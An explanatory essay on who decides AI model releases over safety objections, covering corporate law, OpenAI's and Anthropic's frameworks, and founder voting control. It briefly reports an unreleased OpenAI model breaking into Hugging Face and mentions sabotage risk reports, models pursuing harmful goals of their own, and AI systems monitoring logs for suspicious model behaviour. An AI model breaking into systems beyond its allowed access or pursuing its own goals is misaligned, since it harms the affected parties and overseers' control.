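# Executive Power over Safety Decisions in AI Companies

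## What does it mean for one executive to override safety dissent?

Executive power over safety decisions in AI companies is the authority of one person, usually the chief executive, to approve the training, internal use or release of an AI model against the advice of the company's safety staff. An override occurs when someone with the authority to decide goes ahead despite a safety objection they knew about. The issue arises because AI developers test their own models for severe dangers, such as helping someone build biological weapons, and decide for themselves whether the results are good enough.

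*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety rules of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether the company may train a model further, use it internally or release it. It also found too little challenge from boards of directors. Its evidence comes from documents, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice than on paper.

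Overriding a safety objection is not in itself misconduct. No set of safeguards removes all danger, so somebody has to accept the risk that remains. If any objection could stop any release, whoever objected would have unchecked power over releases.

### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

In an American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff. Delaware law matters most because many large American companies incorporate there. In *Roven v. Cotter*, the Delaware Court of Chancery describes directors as having overall responsibility for managing the company, and *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state's website, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. The head of a safety team usually answers to the chief executive or to someone the chief executive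 appointed.

Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove directors, usually without giving a reason. Because this power depends on votes rather than money invested, a founder with dual-class shares (where one class carries more votes per share than the other) may be able to remove the directors who supervise that founder. In start-ups, investors often have this power instead. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms take board seats in return for their money, often own most of the votes, and use the board to influence who runs the company.

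Under the same statute, the board manages the company unless the law or the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. The charter could therefore require the consent of a named safety body before any release, or the board could give a committee of directors its own powers over releases. A promise in an ordinary company policy is weaker, since whoever controls the policy can amend it.

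Directors' two main duties to the company and its stockholders are loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own, and care, which means informing themselves and reading critically what management gives them. Courts seldom second-guess their decisions. Under the business judgment rule, even an unwise decision stands if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. Judges generally find a breach of the duty of care only when there was gross negligence. A board that reads a safety team's objection, questions both sides and lets the launch go ahead has very probably done its legal duty, even if the launch ends badly. Its legal position is weaker if it ignores breaches of law, because loyalty includes a good-faith effort to monitor whether senior managers comply with the rules that bind the company.

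The public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted, changes directors' goals more than the risks they face. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so benefits stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026). Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires PBC directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

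Enforcement is weak, however. The directors owe no duty to those affected people. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies the law unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Stockholders can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion of stock. Cooley notes that since 2020, a company has been able to give up PBC status without the supermajority vote that Delaware used to require.

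The first court ruling on these duties came in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, describes a financing that would raise investors' share of a PBC's stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it. The judge accepted that the directors' duties had a different purpose from those in a conventional company, but dismissed the claims. The dispute was about money, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a dangerous release. The statute's text lets PBC directors back a costly safety objection with little risk of a stockholder suit, and it gives them almost as much freedom to reject one.

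### The decisions at stake

The most visible decision that a chief executive may control is whether to release a model. Before that, the executive may decide whether to start a training run and whether to let staff use the new model inside the company. The executive may also decide when to change the safety rules, and how many people, how much computing power and how many weeks the safety team gets. A team with three days to test a model may raise no objection simply because it has not found the problem yet.

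Those rules usually take the form of a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most frameworks, the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and tests its models against them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company commits to having certain safeguards in place before continuing. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

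California made this voluntary practice a legal duty for the largest developers in 2025. Its law SB 53 requires them to publish a framework and comply with it (reproduced in the AGORA database entry *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as one.

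Frameworks tend to describe the decision procedure more clearly than who prevails in a disagreement. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies at least half marks for setting out how they reach go/no-go decisions, but found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. A company can describe every step up to the meeting without specifying what happens if the participants disagree.

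### One launch under three kinds of power

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday its safety team reports that users can get around the safeguards against hacking just by rewording their requests, and it asks for two more weeks.

If the team has advisory power, it has the right to be heard before a decision but can't prevent it. It can present the finding to the chief executive and argue until Friday morning. It may well succeed, since few executives want a public failure that their own staff predicted. But if the chief executive remains unconvinced, the launch goes ahead. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of staff who review models and advise the company's leadership, had this kind of power under the rules that Stelling and colleagues examined. Those rules also allowed the leadership to "make decisions without the SAG's participation".

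A veto is the power to block a decision until the holder agrees. If the team has a veto, the chief executive can't launch on Friday without satisfying the team first. The chief executive now has to persuade the team, rather than the other way around, and an overcautious team can hold up a harmless product. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single project to build AI with general, human-like ability, proposes one way to limit such delays. Any worried staff member could trigger a short halt, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people.

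Anthropic's rules do require consent, but from overseers rather than the safety team. The requirement applies when the company's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk that its model adds to what already exists. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of its board.

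A power of reversal lets its holder undo or change a decision someone has already made. Stelling and colleagues quote rules that gave OpenAI's board this power: it "may reverse a decision". In the invented case, the board can call off the launch if it hears of the objection on Wednesday and meets on Thursday, which has the same effect as a veto. But if it doesn't hear until Saturday and meets on Tuesday, the public will already have had the model for four days.

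What a meeting held after a release can still achieve depends on how the model was released. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how a company that runs the model on its own computers can revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. These steps can prevent further attacks but cannot undo one that has already happened.

Suppose that on Friday the company published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. The board's order would then bind only the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can take the files down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but nobody can recall all the existing copies. Determined users can still find one and strip out its safety mechanisms without the developer's knowledge. *Toward a Threat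 Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. It does not count recommending a stop or requesting a delay as control. It also treats the power to stop a decision as unproven until someone has used or tested it. That seems right for a veto that exists on paper, particularly if the chief executive can dismiss the person who holds it.

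### Five acts that pass for an override

People use "override" loosely for several kinds of conduct, and each requires different evidence. In the simplest case, a chief executive reads a safety objection and launches anyway. Proving this requires an objection dated before the decision, evidence that the decision-maker received it, and the decision itself. A former employee's recollection that safety staff were worried is not enough, because it doesn't show that the decision-maker knew. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for reviewing decisions, want companies to record in advance whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge.

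A bypass, in which the company launches without the safety review its rules require, leaves less evidence because nobody formally objects. Proving it requires the wording of the rule at the time of launch and evidence that the review was never completed or was dated after the launch. Vague wording can make a bypass impossible to prove. If a framework requires testing only "as appropriate", an outsider can hardly show that the company skipped anything.

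An executive may also keep the objection from the directors who oversee the decision. If the directors ask about open safety concerns and are told there are none, they won't know to use their power to reverse the decision. The law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on what an officer tells them. Anyone accusing the executive would have to show what the executive knew, what the directors asked for or had a right to see, and what they received. The best-known related accusation came from OpenAI's board, which said when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 that he was "not consistently candid" with it. That phrase does not by itself establish that he hid a safety objection.

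A company can also act against the objectors themselves. It can dismiss them, move them to other work, close their team, or deny the team the staff and computing power it needs. Budgets are better evidence than dismissals, because one can compare what the company promised with what it delivered. Companies reorganise for many reasons, so a departure soon after an objection is suspicious, but only internal messages or the treatment of colleagues who kept quiet can confirm that the two are connected.

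Finally, the company can rewrite its safety framework to permit a launch that the old version prohibited. Comparing two dated versions is enough to prove the change, but not the motive. Such revisions are routine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in its commitments between February and August 2025, and they point out that without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or is backsliding. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length when version 3 dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) presented that version as an improvement on a "voluntary framework" whose shortcomings it had learned from experience. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification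 for any material change within 30 days. As written, the law appears to let a company change its framework, launch a model two days later and explain the change after the launch.

This evidence doesn't show whether the objection was correct. The safety team may have misread its tests, or the hacking help may be no better than what free tools already offer. A month without incidents after the launch wouldn't prove the chief executive right either, since that may have been luck. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. By that standard, the chief executive could launch on Friday over the team's objection and still have made a good decision.

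## Who has the last word under the companies' safety rules?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates has the last word on a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with one other executive, and in one situation the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also agree. These arrangements are set out in the companies' published rules, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026 and OpenAI was rewriting by August.

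### From test results to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI issued the first version of its main safety policy in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, that version set up the SAG and a Preparedness team. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under it, OpenAI tracks whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research.

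Each of these abilities has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model might find unknown flaws in many heavily protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

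The procedure starts with automated tests. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The SAG bases its judgement on both the scores and how far it can trust the tests. Before deciding, it can ask for slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

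A model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Staff therefore write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

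None of these findings binds the company. Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". That one person makes all final decisions, including go/no-go decisions, and accepts any residual risk.

### Advisers chosen by the person they advise

The same person appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and Leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says it aims to combine experience with fresh views, and one-year terms are fairly common on committees. But the framework doesn't protect members from losing their seats for giving unwelcome advice, so an executive who wanted a more agreeable group could replace them when their terms end.

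Appendix B also allows Leadership to decide without the SAG taking part. It states that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The clause sensibly prevents the SAG from effectively vetoing a launch by never finishing its review.

However, the clause covers far more than slow reviews. It sets no minimum wait for Leadership and doesn't require an emergency, which the framework handles through a separate fast-track procedure. The framework assigns the SAG a review of every release it covers, but the clause as written lets the chief executive approve a model that the SAG has not yet examined. This makes a bypass very hard to prove at OpenAI.

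The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand information. But the framework sets no deadline for telling directors that the SAG has objected, and a release does not have to wait while they consider the objection.

OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so they could discover that the SAG had been overridden. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but not the SAG's recommendation, so the public may not learn whether the company's own advisers supported the launch.

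Changes to the framework follow the same route as releases. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive then decides under the "standard decision-making process". The framework does not require the board's approval, although the board could presumably reverse a change, as it could any other decision.

### Does the framework guarantee any safeguards?

A harsh reading of these clauses is that the framework guarantees no protection at all, since no particular safeguard has to exist before any release. Every requirement depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The SAG gives an opinion on that, but the chief executive can reject the opinion or decide without it, and can also accept any remaining risk. An appendix lists many possible safeguards, but OpenAI calls them illustrative and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist.

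The framework's text supports most of this argument, but the conclusion goes too far. A High model "must have" safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, it must "halt further development". A chief executive who released a High model with no protection against misuse would break the policy, whatever the SAG had advised. But the framework lets the chief executive judge whether safeguards are adequate, so one who reviewed a thin set and judged it sufficient would not break the policy.

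It also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. None of these conditions requires extra approval, so this decision also falls to the chief executive.

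### The first model rated Critical

OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework in August 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was already dealing with the consequences of another unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A chief executive with the last word can also use it to slow development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in response to both events, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI said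 its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra came out on 3 September.

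It is hard to tell whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule. The framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI halted only some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. In its defence, the rating was unconfirmed for most of August, and the new security requirements may have been the required specification. However, OpenAI had considered the danger serious enough to impose its strictest controls, and it continued some training and testing of Astra throughout. The framework provides no way to settle the question other than the company's own judgement.

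In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI expected to make updates before any of its models reached Critical. But on 18 August, eleven days after the company concluded that Astra might already have reached that level, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework to put that into practice.

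Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, names the person who approved the launch or mentions the SAG's recommendation. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these documents whether the SAG endorsed the launch or was overridden, even though the model was the most dangerous OpenAI had released.

Some staff did gain the power to stop work on a smaller scale. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, automated systems monitor training runs and alert the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also introduced a "blocking" test of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, before anyone uses it internally. Both measures come closer to a veto than anything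 in Appendix B, although OpenAI has not explained in these announcements who can lift the block.

The SAG's advice also depends on the people who prepare the evidence, and Leadership controls their resources. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

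### A second framework, written for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also adds risks that the older framework doesn't track as separate categories, such as large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

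OpenAI's rule on release is firmer in tone. The company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. This record could be valuable after an accident because it would show what the company believed at the time.

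The new framework, though, just refers readers back to Appendix B on who decides. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and OpenAI has named this document as its framework under that law. A chief executive who overrules the SAG is still following the published procedure. Releasing a model with an unacceptable level of risk would violate the framework, but OpenAI again judges what is acceptable.

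European law adds a role for the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. The framework gives its directors "oversight" of severe risks there, but no express power to stop or reverse a release. Material changes to the framework go to both the Irish directors and the SSC "for oversight", but neither body has to approve them. OpenAI publishes its reasons for a change within 30 days.

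### Two executives at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) organises decisions around Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It explains what the models can do, how well the protections work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a new model is significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next report.

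Anthropic's experts draft the report, and the company asks other staff to look for weaknesses in it and usually consults outsiders too. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that depend on it.

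Once Anthropic's executives have approved the report, they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust. This duty is stronger than OpenAI's. Anthropic's directors receive the staff's criticism without asking for it, whereas OpenAI's framework gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and leaves it to request more. However, Anthropic's directors receive the material after the executives have decided.

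The RSO may have a veto over the chief executive. The officer's duties include approving decisions on development and deployment, and the procedure seems to require both executives to agree. But Anthropic has not said what happens if they disagree. The policy calls the RSO "a designated member of staff" but does not specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them. If the chief executive can remove the RSO, the veto would be weakest in the disputes between them that matter most.

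Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of going ahead if its case rests even partly on marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high. But the board and the Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision.

The policy has no test for what counts as major. The RSO makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, so one of the two executives whose decision would need approval probably also decides whether it needs approval. The two executives could avoid a vote by justifying their decision on other grounds, such as that the risk is low in absolute terms. The directors and trustees would still receive the report, and they could object that the executives had misdescribed their reasoning.

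Much depends on Anthropic's own assessment. In August 2026, according to Axios, the company said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. That may well have been right, but the company was judging safeguards it had chosen itself.

Changing the safety policy is harder at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must approve them. The board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto a change.

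### How Anthropic rewrote its own commitment

Board approval does not prevent large changes, such as those Anthropic made in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Particular abilities triggered particular sets of protections. Someone on the safety staff could therefore make the very strong objection that a model had crossed a threshold, the required protections were not ready, and the company's own rules forbade it to continue.

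Version 3.0 split the old promise into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

For AI that could do the work of the company's entire research staff, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are much stricter than its own plan. It recommends that companies make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require restrictions on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Its own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical development work, and AI systems that search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic thus recommends that all companies restrict what a chief executive can do with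 a dangerous model, but it does not promise to do so alone.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also considered fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models whose abilities nobody could describe in detail.

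The argument has force, because a unilateral pause protects the public only if it lowers the total danger, and it might not. But the same reasoning could justify carrying on in almost any race, and Anthropic itself decides whether it is in one. The old promise was valuable partly because it didn't depend on the company's opinion of its rivals, whom an ambitious executive has every reason to call reckless.

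Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay a model in two situations. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay such a model if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Version 3.1, issued in April 2026, clarified that the company may pause in other circumstances, but it is not required to.

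The timing of the rewrite has two plausible explanations. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case about the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals of their own. A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic loosened its rules just as they were about to apply, but a company that honestly foresaw a problem with its rules would also revise them around then. Anthropic had also chosen to publish a sabotage risk report on its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

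Earlier revisions show a similar mixture. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small failures to follow its first policy, including a round of tests that it had finished three days late. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often at the expense of thoroughness. The same revision moved away from having the board approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard had to withstand. But Version 3.2, from April 2026, added oversight by letting the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

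Version 3.0 changes the balance of power inside the company mainly by giving safety objections less force. Under the old policy, a chief executive who released a model without the required protections would have broken the rules, although people inside the company still judged whether the protections were adequate. Under the new one, the chief executive and the RSO have to explain in writing why the benefits justify the risk. Inadequate protections weaken their case, but in most circumstances no longer prohibit the release.

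### The two procedures compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and RSO |
| Advice beforehand | SAG, which Leadership can leave out | Internal experts, other staff and usually outsiders |
| Who appoints the advisers or second decision-maker | Chief executive or a designated person appoints the SAG | Policy does not specify who appoints the RSO |
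| Consent of overseers | Not required | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Express power of reversal | Board | None in the policy |
| Information for overseers | SSC has visibility and can demand reports | Board and Trust receive the decision, report and staff feedback |
| Changes to the rules | Chief executive or a designated person, after SAG advice | Board, in consultation with the Trust |

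Anthropic's procedure spreads the decision more widely than OpenAI's, since it involves a second executive and reserves changes to the rules for the board. OpenAI's has the advantage of expressly letting the board reverse a release. Anthropic's directors presumably have a similar power through their general authority over the company, but staff who wanted to appeal to them could not cite a clause in the policy that provides for it.

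### How the rest of the industry scores

Both companies have written down more than is usual. In a study published by the AI risk organisation SaferAI in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the overall scores were low.

A company's rules could also provide for an executive risk officer, a senior manager who is mainly responsible for risk and has no product to launch. Large banks commonly have one. Without one, the chief executive may hear the case against a release only from lower-ranking staff or from executives with a stake in the launch.

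Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents rather than their practice. Anthropic replaced its policy two months after the study appeared, and OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework three months after that, so the scores for those two companies no longer describe all the rules their executives work under.

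## What happens when a founder controls the votes?

Safety rules restrain a chief executive only if somebody can enforce them, and inside a company, enforcement is mainly the board's job. A founder who holds most of the votes chooses the board. Mark Zuckerberg has this control at Meta, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the two founders have a majority only if they vote together, and neither is chief executive.

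### How 13% of the shares becomes 60% of the votes

Most companies give each share one vote. A company with dual-class shares sells one-vote shares to the public, while the founder keeps shares that usually carry ten votes each.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 87, with one vote each. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%. Because the same shareholders vote on every board seat, the founder can win all of the seats, not just 60% of them, even if everyone else votes the other way.

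The founder can also sell much of that stake and keep control. A founder who owns a fraction *x* of the shares has 10*x* votes for every 1 − *x* votes held by others. The founder keeps a majority as long as 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means owning more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. With ten shares left out of 100, the founder would win by 100 votes to 90, but with nine, the founder would lose by 91 to 90.

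Meta closely resembles the invented company. Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting. He controlled about 13.5% of the shares, based on the share counts in the same document. His margin is wider in practice because some small shareholders never vote. Meta (2026) reported that shares with 92.19% of the votes were present or represented at its meeting that May, and Zuckerberg held about two thirds of those votes.

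Musk holds a larger share of the votes at SpaceX than Zuckerberg does at Meta, and he owns far more of the company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed days before the company went public in June, put him at about 82.4% of the votes after the sale. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) gave a figure of more than 85% in August, counting stock options. It also calculated that SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, would reduce Musk's voting power by less than one percentage point. He can therefore pay for very large acquisitions in SpaceX stock without risking his control.

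In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before building it into a leader in AI. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes him describing that share as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned". His share of the votes at SpaceX is more than three times as large.

Alphabet's two founders together hold a majority of its votes, though neither does alone. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes on 6 April 2026 and Sergey Brin had 25.3%, a total of 52.7%. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had less than 1%. Alphabet pays staff and directors with a third class of share that carries no votes, so it can issue stock without diluting the founders' voting power.

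| | Meta | SpaceX | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Zuckerberg | Musk | Pichai |
| Founders' votes | Zuckerberg 60.8% | Musk 82.4% | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Holders of ten-vote shares, mostly Musk | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |

### A board that can advise but hardly dismiss

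If Meta's directors concluded that Zuckerberg had released a dangerous model against good advice and dismissed him as chief executive, he would still have 60.8% of the votes. He could replace the directors at the next annual meeting, if not sooner, and the new board could reappoint him. The directors would know this before they voted, so dismissing him would make sense only if they expected him to accept it.

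When a founder controls the votes, the directors' power is in practice close to advisory. They can still question the founder, ask for reports and argue. They can also resign in public, which would embarrass the company and might alarm its investors and staff.

Under SpaceX's charter, the board lacks even the formal power to remove Musk as chief executive. Only holders of the company's ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns most of those shares. Fund overseers pointed out in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common", because boards usually keep the right to remove a chief executive (Miami Herald, *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*).

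Stock exchange rules do little to limit a founder who controls the votes. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, meaning they have no ties that would interfere with their judgement. It exempts any "controlled company", one in which a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX told investors that it would use some of the exemptions for controlled companies. It also warned that some of its directors and key employees may have conflicts of interest because they work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards.

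Meta qualifies for the exemptions but chooses not to use them. Of the twelve people it nominated to its board in 2026, all but Zuckerberg count as independent. One committee of independent directors oversees whether products comply with the law, including in generative AI and the wellbeing of young users. Another considers strategy and risk. These directors may well ask harder questions than Musk's colleagues would. But Nasdaq's test for independence is based on a director's ties to the company, so a director can pass it while depending on Zuckerberg's votes for re-election every year.

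Meta's directors would be harder for anyone, including Mark Zuckerberg, to replace if he lost his majority of the votes. Under the company's charter, the board would then split into three groups, with only one up for election each year, so an opponent would need to win at two annual meetings to replace most of the directors. Companies usually adopt this arrangement to fend off takeovers, and Meta acknowledges that it could delay a change of control.

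Alphabet's board could dismiss Pichai if he rejected a serious warning from Google's AI safety staff, and he has too few votes to remove the directors or reverse their decision. Page and Brin have enough if they vote together. Both are directors, and they sit with Pichai on the board's executive committee, which Page chairs. Someone at Google who objects to a decision by Pichai can therefore appeal to two people with more power than he has. This helps only if the founders care about the objection, and they could just as easily protect a chief executive whom the independent directors wanted to remove.

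None of the three companies makes up for this with a strong risk officer, at least on paper. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's safety framework described such an executive in detail. The frameworks of Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a related role.

### The case for founder control

Meta's board defends dual-class shares by arguing that they let directors and managers focus on the long term. The same argument can apply to safety. A chief executive without many votes may fear that investors will revolt if a rival releases a better model first. Zuckerberg or Musk could hold back a profitable model for a year, and no coalition of shareholders could remove him.

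Some investors oppose dual-class shares. Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), which explains the British pension investor's voting at Meta, cites research finding that any early advantages of the structure fade rapidly, and argues that it weakens accountability and entrenches control. ICCR (2026), an investor group that campaigns on corporate responsibility, has pointed out to shareholders that Meta's own filings list the founder's control as a risk for buyers of its ordinary shares.

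Neither side's argument is specifically about dangerous products. Control of the votes makes a founder's decision hard to reverse, whether it is cautious or reckless, so safety at such a company depends unusually heavily on one person's judgement. It can also let a founder take risks while other shareholders bear most of the losses. Zuckerberg casts 60.8% of Meta's votes, but if a bad decision lowers the company's value, his shares bear only about 13.5% of the loss.

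### What the other shareholders can do

An investor's simplest option is to sell. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, which hurts a founder whose wealth is mostly in the company. But selling doesn't change who holds the ten-vote shares, and the investor loses whatever small influence they had.

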